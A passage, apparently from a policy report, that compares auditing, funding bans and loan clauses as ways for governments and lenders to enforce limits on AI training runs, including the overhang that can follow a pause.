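Rules on research computing and training runs are harder to enforce than a lending rule because someone has to check how the chips are used. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as employees and protect whistleblowers, and thinks this would be enough within the US. Koonin's objection about verification is stronger abroad, where a government might not admit the auditors. Financial records are easier to get, but they only show who paid for a data center, not whether it was used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

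Bans on training runs and bans on funding would also have different effects after a government lifted them. felipecalerof warns that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so progress afterward can be unusually fast, a problem known as an overhang. After a ban on training runs, developers could start large runs the next day on chips they already had. After a ban on funding, they would first have to build the data centers they lacked, which could take another one to three years. A temporary financial rule could therefore keep slowing developers after it ended, though better algorithms would still let them do more with the chips they had.

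Lenders can also help enforce limits on chips. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms about US chip export rules to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain. A government could ask for similar clauses on training runs, so that a borrower who exceeded a limit would risk default. Such a clause would give a neocloud a strong reason to check what its customers were doing, but it would not bind a company that builds with its own cash.
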